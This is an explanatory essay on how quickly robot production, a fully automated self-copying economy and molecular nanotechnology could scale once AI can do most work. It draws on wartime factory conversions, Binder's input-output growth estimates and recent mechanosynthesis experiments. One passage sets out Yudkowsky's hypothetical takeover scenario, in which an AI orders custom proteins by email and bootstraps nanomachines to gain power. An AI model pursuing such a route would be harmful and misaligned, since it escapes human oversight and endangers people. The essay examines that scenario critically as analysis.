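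The estimate of floor space relies on a target set by Agility, an American robot maker that hopes to produce 10,000 humanoids a year in a plant of 70,000 square feet. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of that target. The plant currently makes 150 to 500, but their assumption is still reasonable for a mature factory because car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot.

The fastest builders in China could finish such a factory in 6 to 9 months, while in the West a new one usually takes two years or more. Refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. That is much faster than the wartime average of 23 months for engine plants. But Ford was switching from one kind of vehicle to another, and the wartime figure includes the time to reach full production.

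### Why reducers are scarce

The reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint, is the part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows a motor from 3,000 turns a minute to 30 and multiplies its torque by nearly 100, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 reducers.

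| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Existing factories could therefore supply parts for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as companies made in 2025. Reaching even that number would require using every reducer for humanoids, including those that makers of industrial robots now buy.

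Reducers are hard to make because the gears must fit together with almost no free play. If a shoulder joint can move by a sixtieth of a degree before its gears engage, a hand 70 centimetres away moves by 0.2 millimetres, and every other joint in the arm adds to the error. Manufacturers have to shape the teeth to within thousandths of a millimetre, and the gears must stay accurate under heavy loads. But manufacturers don't need the extremely clean rooms that chip makers use, and Chinese companies are already expanding quickly.

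Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. If demand jumped, they think output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold by 2030, but with little increase in the first year. They don't break this delay down into stages. Reducer makers would presumably have to order more precision grinding machines, so they could face a wait for machine tools like the one aircraft companies faced in 1941.

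Accounting for both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable three years after demand jumps. They consider 5 million to 10 million plausible, and say more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The robots' design could change these figures a great deal. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 motor-driven joints in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers. A warehouse robot could have simple grippers, and one on wheels would not need the reducers used in legs. Simpler robots would make sense in an AI economy if physical work were needed soon.

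### A million robots a month

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much faster expansion. In the scenario, superintelligent AIs direct the conversion of car plants to robot production, and about a year later the plants make roughly a million robots a month. *AI 2027* uses the wartime conversions as its precedent and assumes that superintelligence would make the process faster.

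There would be enough factory space. At Denain and Rivière's figure of 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, making 12 million a year would take about 133 million square feet. The world's car plants make around 90 million vehicles a year, which implies they have about 900 million square feet, so the robots would need about a seventh of it.

Reaching full production in 12 months would require moving about twice as fast as the average wartime conversion of a car-engine plant and three times as fast as Willow Run. Better management could provide much of that speedup. Willow Run took about two years to go from its first bomber to full production, and an AI that settled the design early and guided every worker could probably have cut that time considerably.

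The supply of parts is the main reason to doubt the scenario. Making 12 million robots a year like Denain and Rivière's humanoid would take 24 times the present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, about ten times that of torque sensors and precise position sensors, and eight times that of roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Denain and Rivière's most optimistic range for reducers would just about allow 12 million humanoids a year, but after three years instead of one.

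However, they count only factories that already make precision reducers. Car companies have many machines for cutting and grinding gears, and automatic gearboxes contain planetary gears. These companies might be able to convert some of the machines to make reducers. Their predecessors converted far more of their tools than they had said they could. Robot joints need greater precision than most gearboxes, so nobody can be sure how many of the machines would be precise enough.

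Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a much higher estimate of a billion robots a year within five years, made in converted car plants and other existing factories. He bases this on the weight of material that the factories handle. A humanoid weighs perhaps a twentieth as much as a car, so the car industry could make well over a billion, though a comparison based on floor space gives only about 80 million.

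Floor space is probably the better guide for the first few years. A small robot still has dozens of joints that someone has to assemble and test, and making a product 20 times lighter doesn't make it 20 times easier to assemble. Factories could become much denser later, as the aircraft plants did during the war.

Todd's cost estimate is easier to accept. Writing for 80,000 Hours, he assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 today and that every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. Ten doublings would multiply production by about 1,000 and cut the cost to about $10,700. Falling costs would help keep demand high but would not shorten the wait for parts.

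### Idle capacity, state orders and known designs

Wartime manufacturers started with a lot of idle capacity after a decade of economic depression. Car plants could provide similar spare capacity if they stopped making cars, as they did in 1942. This would free up floor space, steel, copper and trained workers. But the plants would not contain a stock of precision reducers, so an AI-run expansion that began without warning would have to build up that supply first.

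The government's wartime powers are harder to replace. American officials could ban car production, decide who received aluminium and guarantee payment for new plants even if the war ended early. A rich AI company could buy factories and offer suppliers long contracts, but it could not order other buyers to give up their parts. Denain and Rivière point out that demand for robots able to replace most manual workers might be far larger than in any of their past cases. Higher prices could then persuade some of those buyers to sell their parts, though governments could still convert entire industries faster.

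The comparison with wartime production is weakest on design. The B-24 had first flown in December 1939, 16 months before Ford broke ground at Willow Run. For combat aircraft whose design began after 1938, manufacturers took about three years on average to get from the first drawings to the 500th aircraft, and the quickest, the P-51 fighter, took two. By contrast, no company has yet shown a humanoid robot that can do most manual jobs. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and that developers rarely demonstrate robots transferring their skills to new tasks.

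If Cotra is right that robots mainly need better software, companies could update the ones already in use, whereas the air force had to send its bombers to mechanics. A manufacturer could then safely build robots in large numbers before they were fully capable. But if the hands or joints needed changes, it would face Ford's choice between stopping the line to retool and building machines that needed more work afterward.

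## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Denain and Rivière's estimates leave out robots that help build more robots. If robots and AI could do every job in the supply chain, from digging ore to assembling machines, industry could make everything it needs to grow, including its workforce. Published estimates suggest that such an economy could double about once a year with today's production methods, although the first doubling would take several years.

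### Why workers limit growth

A company that builds a second factory today has to find a second set of workers. When everyone has a job, each extra machine adds less than the last, because there is nobody free to run it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that in neoclassical growth models, once an economy reaches the limit of its technology, output per person grows only with new ideas.

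Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that doubling every input should double output, since companies could set up an identical copy of each production process. They can double their machines and buildings but can't manufacture people. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls slow-growing human labour the main drag on growth and suggests that AI "digital workers" could ease it directly. Robots could do the same for physical work.

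According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would help little without workers to staff them. An automated economy could put most of its output into expansion, so it could grow quickly without any inventions beyond the AI and robots.

### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers were designing self-copying industry long before AI could have run it. *Advanced automation for space missions* describes a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980 that considered four future missions, including a factory on the Moon that would copy itself. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes a plan to land a 100-ton "seed" that would use only lunar materials and established processing methods. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes a remotely controlled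 factory that could make many products and build copies that could also copy themselves. The designers aimed for a replication time of one year.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts a NASA comparison that shows how much time self-copying could save. A working group wanted a million tons of solar cells made from lunar materials. A 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make them. If the plant and its copies each built one new plant a year, there would be 4,096 plants after 12 years, and together they could then make the cells in about a year and a half.

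The copying works only if the factory can make all or nearly all of its own parts. If 1% of its mass had to come from Earth, each 100-ton copy would need a one-ton shipment, or about 4,100 tons for the whole fleet. The designers argued that a fairly simple set of machines could make the parts. To prove it, they would have needed a list of every screw, rod and spring in the factory and a way to make each one within the year. The one-year figure was therefore an untested design target.

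### AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar describe an expansion in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanoscale machines take over. The first stage could start soonest because it needs no new hardware beyond sensors such as phone cameras, which would let an AI watch people work and advise them in real time.

| Change | Increase in physical output | Reason |
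|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over move to physical jobs |
| All three | About 10 times | The product is 12, which they round down |

A tenfold increase is probably too high, at least for the first few years. Twice as many workers who each work twice as fast would need far more materials and machines. The factors also overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers.

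Binder gives much lower figures for management in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He reports that a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest comes from location, pricing and measurement errors. On those figures, better management would raise factory output by less than 20%.

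### Robot factories and experience curves

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how fast it could double if robots built robots with today's physical technology.

Davidson and Hadshar place more trust in an estimate based on factory output. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as that capital is worth. The gain from running day and night would outweigh the cost of labour, and better control by AI could make the process two to four times faster. They settle on a doubling time of a year or less.

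Another estimate starts from wages. A humanoid robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average worker, could do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories costs more than using existing ones, and building them quickly costs even more, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about a year.

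Neither calculation properly counts the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. A self-copying economy would have to copy those too, and power stations in particular need a lot of equipment relative to their output.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as manufacturers gain experience. The cost of a product typically falls by a similar percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. If robots take half as much machine time and material to make, the existing robots can make twice as many new robots a year, so their growth rate doubles.

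How soon that happens depends on how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals, 1 to 2.5 for hardware, and 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are a well-known exception, at 0.2. For robots, they expect between 1 and 5. The table below starts with a doubling time of one year and halves it each time the cost halves.

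| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for the stock to double nine times (about 500-fold) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 years and 3 months |
| 5 | 7 years |
| No learning | 9 years |

If the doubling time kept halving after every three doublings, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so physical limits must stop the acceleration at some point. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times might eventually reach days or weeks.

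Past experience curves are also a poor guide to how quickly growth could accelerate once robots make robots. The curves usually measure cost in money, and costs often fall because producers need fewer workers, which helps little once robots have made labour cheap. Binder calculates that the rate at which American industry could copy itself, if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades companies saved labour by installing more machinery, which a self-copying economy would also have to make. Engineers in an automated economy would try to save machinery instead, so growth could still accelerate.

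### A two-industry economy

Binder includes the whole supply chain by using the 2017 US input-output tables, which record in dollars what 398 industries bought from one another. Companion tables show what equipment and buildings each industry has and how fast these wear out.

If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, the balance for each product, as set out in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is

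x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of what every industry produces in a year. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need in order to grow. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g that satisfies such a system. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate.

A made-up economy with only two industries, one for materials and one for machines, shows how it works.

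- Making a tonne of materials uses up 0.2 tonnes of materials and keeps 0.75 of a machine busy for a year.
- Making a machine uses up 0.8 tonnes of materials and keeps half a machine busy for a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose this economy has 125 machines.

1. It uses 75 of them to make materials, at a rate of 100 tonnes a year.
2. It uses the other 50 to make machines, at a rate of 100 a year.
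3. The materials industry uses up 20 tonnes and the machine industry uses up 80, so nothing is left over.
4. Of the 100 new machines, 12.5 replace worn-out ones and 87.5 are additions.
5. The growth rate is 87.5 / 125, or 0.70 a year, so the economy doubles in about a year.

If every machine needed a human operator and there were only 125 people, the next machine would stand idle and growth would stop.

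Growth also depends on the mix of industries. If 100 of the machines could only make materials, the other 25 would make 50 machines a year. The economy would grow at 0.30 a year at first, and half of its materials would go to waste. It would have to build more machine-making machines before it could reach 0.70.

Delays also reduce growth. If each new machine took six months to transport and install, the growth rate would fall from 0.70 to about 0.52, and the economy would double in 16 months.

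### Binder's estimates

The table gives Binder's annual growth rates as he adds costs one at a time. "Emergency" means that factories run around the clock, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance. "Non-stop" is a theoretical maximum in which they never stop. The doubling times are for the emergency column.

| What the calculation includes | Present use of factories | Emergency | Non-stop | Doubling time |
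|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 10.5 months |
| Also costlier resources | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Also construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months (1.2 years) |
| Also consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

Robots and computing make little difference to growth because they are cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, and that one server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred. If both cost ten times as much, growth in the emergency case would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. The computing figure is very uncertain because estimates of how much computing an AI needs to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that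 AI workers needing 1,000 times as much computing could slow growth severely, though he expects that cost to fall quickly.

For resources, Binder doubles the equipment that mines and wells need. This may be too little for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would reduce the 0.79 to 0.45, even at the costs he expects for 2030. A reader objected that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The much faster solar power system he designed could remove this limit, but it doesn't exist yet.

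Construction lags reduce growth less than the years needed to open a mine or a chip factory might suggest. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders use materials gradually, the average wait is about half the construction time, so a six-month wait corresponds to a one-year project. Even if buildings took four years, an average wait of two, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.49, provided equipment arrived without delay. The economy would then double in 17 months, because builders would have many projects under way at once.

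Consumption is the largest deduction, and it depends on how much people choose to consume. Binder thinks competition would keep them investing. If two countries could each grow at 0.80 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables. Leaving out the UK and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, the average is 0.54 a year. Germany is the slowest at 0.39. The United States is at the average, so its result is not due to something unusual about American industry. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but he expects it to be somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

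### The first few years

All of these rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. In that mix, machinery accounts for about 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today. Construction would have to rise from under 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest way to get there without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. He measures the economy's size by its energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

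| Assumptions | Energy output doubles after | Doubles again after |
|---|---|---|
| Present use of factories, no lags | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Emergency use, no lags | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Emergency use, half-year lag, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

The last row is the most realistic. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output would not help, because there is a limit to how fast the machinery and construction industries can expand. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of what people could scrap is housing, which contains little that a factory needs, and they are still using most of the rest.

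The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even employ more people during the boom.

The model starts with mature robots and investors who act at once, which makes the transition look too fast. So does its assumption that a single planner directs every industry, because real companies would duplicate some work and misjudge what others were building. But the model also starts from the economy of 2017, which makes the transition look too slow, because companies will probably have automated much more by the time AI can do every job. On balance, four years seems more likely to be too short than too long.

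### Faster ways of producing

Today's production methods suit an economy in which labour is expensive, people have to be present and machines last for decades. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster an economy could grow with methods that already exist or that American industry once used.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, with the fastest construction times achieved so far | 0.68 | 12 months |
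| The same, without offices and other things that only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, cheaper equipment and more use of labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| The best methods from 1947 to 2017, with most of these changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

None of these figures includes costlier resources or consumption.

Cheaper equipment helps because durability is worth little in an economy that grows this fast. If output doubled every year, it would grow about a billion-fold over the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all the machine's work would come when it no longer mattered. A less durable machine that took less material to build would be better. Older methods can also help by reducing the equipment needed. A steel mill from 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel, and robots could now do that work cheaply.

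Binder is most confident about removing offices and services for people. The savings from cheaper equipment are less certain, and the highest figure, 1.84, depends on the AI model Claude's estimates of how far engineers could simplify each kind of machine. The comparison with older methods covers only 97 of the 398 industries, because many products have changed too much since 1947. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

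Construction lags matter more at these speeds. The formula for solar power, g × T × e^(g × L) = 1, also applies to a simple economy with one industry. With a lag L of one year, cutting the payback time T from a year to three months raises the growth rate g only from 0.57 to 1.20 per year. At that point, building faster raises growth more than making machines more productive.

One reader of the third part estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for a hypothetical economy with everything at a fifth of its normal size, since many machines work faster when they are smaller. The reader noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small economy would also have to build full-sized goods eventually.

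### What could keep growth slower

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This argument is convincing for tasks that most people can learn, but less so for a task that only a few hundred specialists can do.

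Restrepo, an economist, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which an economy can grow without. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and the growth of computing power then determines how fast the economy grows. The model is about the long run, so it can't predict how many years a difficult task might take to automate.

Averaging across an industry may also hide a scarce part. A single industry in the tables can include both simple electronic components and the most advanced chips, which require lithography machines that only ASML makes. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could well become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by building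 more plants at once. He also admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that the tables might conceal a problem.

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* offers some support for his view. It argues that specialised equipment, such as the machines that make magnets for MRI scanners, is expensive mainly because the cost of a lot of skilled labour is spread over a few units. Cheap AI labour would reduce that cost. But suppliers of lithography machines also need time to build workshops, so the reader's worry is reasonable for the first few doublings.

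Governments could forbid or delay the expansion, but Binder doubts that they could stop it for long, because a country that allowed it would soon be much richer and stronger than its neighbours. Even a small start could be enough, since in his simplest model an economy that invested only 0.1% of its output in self-copying industry would double in about 12 years. But a small country would need to import advanced chips, and the few countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them could agree not to sell. Regulation could therefore cause longer delays than Binder suggests, at least while production remains so concentrated.

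Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since people need only so many cars. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could absorb at least three doublings. Beyond that, demand might come from governments competing for military power. The tables cover only how much an economy could produce, not whether the people who want the goods could afford them.

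Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder argues that these forecasts are in effect predictions that full automation won't happen. He criticises a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to American output over ten years for essentially assuming that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. That assumption has already failed, since by August 2026 AI was producing original proofs of long-standing mathematical problems. But economists who expect slow or incomplete automation could still be right about the next decade, and Binder's tables contain no evidence about when robots will be able to do every job.

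Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strict regulation will be or how severe physical bottlenecks will be.

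Davidson and Hadshar's note and Binder's series both assume full automation, and neither has been peer reviewed. Davidson and Hadshar call theirs a rough note for discussion. Binder moderately lowered his estimated growth rates in May 2026, after making his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic.

### More output and new technologies

An economy could double every year without inventing anything. Binder's main calculation assumes no research beyond what is needed to create the AI and the robots. After three doublings, the economy would have eight times as much of today's kinds of industry, but its engineers might still not know how to build a nanoscale machine.

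Industrial growth would help researchers who lack equipment. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that some technologies may speed up only after industry starts to expand, because experiments need physical infrastructure. With eight times as many laboratories, researchers could test eight times as many designs at once, but experiments that must be done in sequence would not go any faster.

A new technology may also need only a small part of the economy. The Manhattan Project did not need American industry as a whole to double. A rich AI company could likewise buy the best existing machine tools and laboratories for one project, even if the rest of the economy barely grew.

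If energy output takes about four years to double, any technology that arrives within Cotra's year or two will have to be made by an industrial base not much larger than today's. The AI would need a design that existing factories could make, perhaps with a few new tools, and would have to get it right in very few attempts.

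## Building nanoscale machines

Molecular nanotechnology is the main proposal for avoiding the slow work of opening mines and building factories. Its supporters imagine a nanoscale machine that can copy itself using common elements such as carbon. An AI with one such machine and enough material and energy could produce a vast number of them without waiting for the rest of industry to grow.

How soon this could happen depends on how long it takes to build the first copier and how long the copiers then take to multiply. The time to multiply is easy to calculate from a doubling time, but most of the disagreement is about when the first copier will exist.

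### Drexler's proposal

In 1981 the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that people who could design proteins would be able to build molecular machines, which could hold reactive molecules in exact positions. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* worked out what such machines might do. Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random, so they can make only what forms readily under the right conditions. Drexler's machines would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece to form a bond there, a process called mechanosynthesis.

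In a later article, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler says a machine would only have to bring the right molecules together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. He rejects the popular image of tiny fingers picking up single atoms, since the atoms would always belong to molecules. Other machines would join the results into larger and larger blocks, and huge numbers of machines working side by side could make objects metres across.

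Small machines would also be fast for their weight. Suppose an engineer shrinks a robot arm 1,000-fold in every dimension and its tip moves at the same speed as before. The tip has a thousandth of the distance to travel, so the arm can make 1,000 times as many movements a second. The arm and the part it carries both become a billion times lighter, so each movement still shifts the same fraction of the arm's weight. The small arm can therefore move its own weight in parts in a thousandth of the time. A machine of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second would take about 17 minutes to place as many atoms as it contains.

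Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the proposal under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". It understood the promised results to include very powerful computers, very stiff materials and fast assembly of large objects from raw materials. By one definition, the technology would count as important if a kilogram of machinery could make a kilogram of complex products within three days, for $1,000 or less.

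### Yudkowsky's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, described a version of the story that Kevin Kelly criticised as "thinkism". In it, an AI works out how to design proteins, orders some by email, and uses the simple machine they form to build a better one, which builds another. A few days later, the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

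Yudkowsky makes a more recent case for such a route in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. They point out that cells already contain something like a programmable factory, the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and strings amino acids together into proteins. Some of those proteins go on to make non-protein materials, such as bone and wood. They argue that a clever enough designer could therefore use proteins to make a first set of tools, and use those tools to build smaller and stronger ones. They also argue that evolution would be unlikely to find this route even if it were easy, because a partly formed manipulator arm is no use to a cell.

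Part of the scenario has already happened. Designing proteins was extremely hard for decades, but AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts how a protein folds, have made it much easier. Drexler thinks they have removed the obstacle that held up his plan for 40 years. He still says a long chain of developments remains, from engineering whole systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices, each made with the one before. He expects design to be the slow part and AI to set the pace, which supports expectations of fast progress, but several generations of new devices would be hard to develop in a few days.

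Designers can now make proteins that bind to chosen targets or speed up chosen reactions, but usually have to make and test many candidates to find good ones. Nobody has shown a designed protein machine that builds a better machine out of stronger material. A superintelligence might build one much sooner than people would, but doing so clearly involves hard steps besides predicting how proteins fold.

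### From a milligram to 1,000 tonnes

Growing one milligram of working self-copying machines into 1,000 tonnes would take about 40 doublings, because the mass must increase a trillionfold.

| Doubling time | Comparison | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | The bacterium *E. coli* at its fastest | 13 hours |
| 1 hour | Machines based on Drexler's calculations | 40 hours |
| 10 to 20 hours | Many algae | 17 to 33 days |
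| 1 day | | 40 days |
| 1 week | | 40 weeks |
| 6 weeks | Rats in good conditions | 4.6 years |

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to judge how fast an automated economy could eventually copy itself. They exclude bacteria, which may be too simple to build the complicated machines that a modern economy needs. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, but they are weak and can't do much. Rats are a more cautious comparison. From these comparisons, they estimate that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Small machines should copy themselves fastest, partly because they have more surface for their weight, which lets them take in material faster.

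Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so their doubling times leave out the equivalent of mining and refining. Algae are a better comparison because they use sunlight to build themselves from air, water and dissolved minerals. Many still double within a day.

The size of a parcel of custom protein hardly matters if its contents can copy themselves, because starting with a microgram instead of a milligram would mean only ten more doublings. Some critics object that a parcel would contain far too little material to give an AI any real power, but this objection applies mainly to contents that can't copy themselves. With such contents, the AI would have to keep ordering more protein or get its own laboratory, which someone would have to build, equip and perhaps license.

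The last few doublings would also be much harder to supply than the first, because the final doubling alone would produce 500 of the 1,000 tonnes. If the copiers were made of carbon taken from carbon dioxide in the air, they would have only a day to collect all the carbon in about 2.4 cubic kilometres of air. They would also face the limit that energy payback sets for solar power.

A reader made a related point in a comment on *For FAI*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong by someone who has worked in materials science. The reader's physics professor used to say that bacteria are already self-copying machines that could eat everything. Bacteria have not consumed the planet, so fast copying in good conditions does not imply unlimited growth. Another reader replied that people could supply designed machines with electricity and purified ingredients, which wild bacteria don't have. That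 is true, but machines that needed purified ingredients would depend on the refineries they were supposed to replace.

### The attempt to build with diamond

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to make Drexler's idea work. They chose diamond and similar materials because tools that place atoms precisely must be stiff. They hoped to place atoms reliably, assemble complex structures and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

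Nearly all of the collaboration's published work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool that presses a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and then pulls away. Attaching the pair to the diamond released about 3 electronvolts of energy, so that step was easy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by force, but the pull could instead tear the pair off the diamond. In the simulations, a tool containing germanium left the pair in place one time in five, and a version with silicon never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool left the pair in place every time.

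The study also found that two such tools would stick together if their tips touched, and that a tip could pull hydrogen off a neighbouring tool and become useless. A factory would therefore have to keep its tools apart.

Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months, with only a few blurred images of the surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. Diamond's hardness made the work difficult. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, an experimenter can often restore it by pressing it gently into the sample. On diamond, the team had to move the damaged tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The group did much better after switching to silicon, where it used a tip to mechanically flip surface atoms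 like switches.

Supporters of the technology have been far too optimistic about when it would arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would come by 2010, and said Drexler's rough figure a few years earlier had been 2015. A computational physicist who reviewed the diamond work in 2023 guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. The physicist thought some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible in principle, but probably not one made of diamond.

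The collaboration had only one laboratory and much less money than it wanted, so its failure is weak evidence about what a large effort could do. The failure is better evidence of the limits of planning on paper, because years of calculations about the best tool for diamond turned out to be of little use to experimenters who could not get a clear picture of the surface.

### Placing carbon on silicon

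Freitas and Merkle are now part of a much larger team at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. In 2026 this team did on silicon what the diamond project had hoped to do on diamond. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team places pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. Their scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) moves a flat silicon chip over molecules that stand upright on another surface, whereas an ordinary STM moves a sharp needle over a flat surface. Each molecule acts as both needle and tool.

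1. The team cools everything to 4 kelvin (−269°C) in a vacuum. Each tool molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom on the end to keep them from reacting too early.
2. A layer of hydrogen makes the chip's surface unreactive. The team removes two hydrogen atoms from the spot where the carbon should go.
3. A higher voltage knocks the iodine off the tool and exposes the reactive carbon.
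4. The team lines up the tool with the bare spot, turns off the voltage and brings the two together. It then pulls them apart, takes an image and tries again 0.05 nanometres closer, until something changes.
5. When the carbon has bonded to the chip, pulling back breaks its bond to the tool. The carbon pair stays behind and settles across the two bare silicon atoms.

Cowie and colleagues repeated this to draw an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon to pairs already on the chip, turning them into chains of four. The structures lasted as long as the team watched them, up to several weeks.

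*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same company's work on bare silicon, without the layer of hydrogen. There the tool left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then redesigned the tool to always remove silicon.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
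| Placing another pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthening one of the pairs to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthening the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Leaving a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Removing a silicon atom with the redesigned tool, at 4 kelvin | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| The same at 77 kelvin | 100 of 100 | 100% |

These results mean the sceptical accounts of 2023 are now out of date on one point. Moriarty said then that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down was much harder than pushing atoms across a surface, and that nobody had yet assembled even a crude three-dimensional structure with a microscope tip. CBN's team can now deposit carbon routinely, but its structures are still tiny and little more than patterns on a surface. A gear designed on a computer by Drexler's followers would contain about 3,500 atoms, almost 200 times as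 many as the X.

Errors also compound quickly. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is p^n. At 93% per step, nine steps all succeed about half the time, and 100 steps all succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. An even chance of making a million placements without a mistake would require a failure rate of about 0.7 in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than CBN's 7%.

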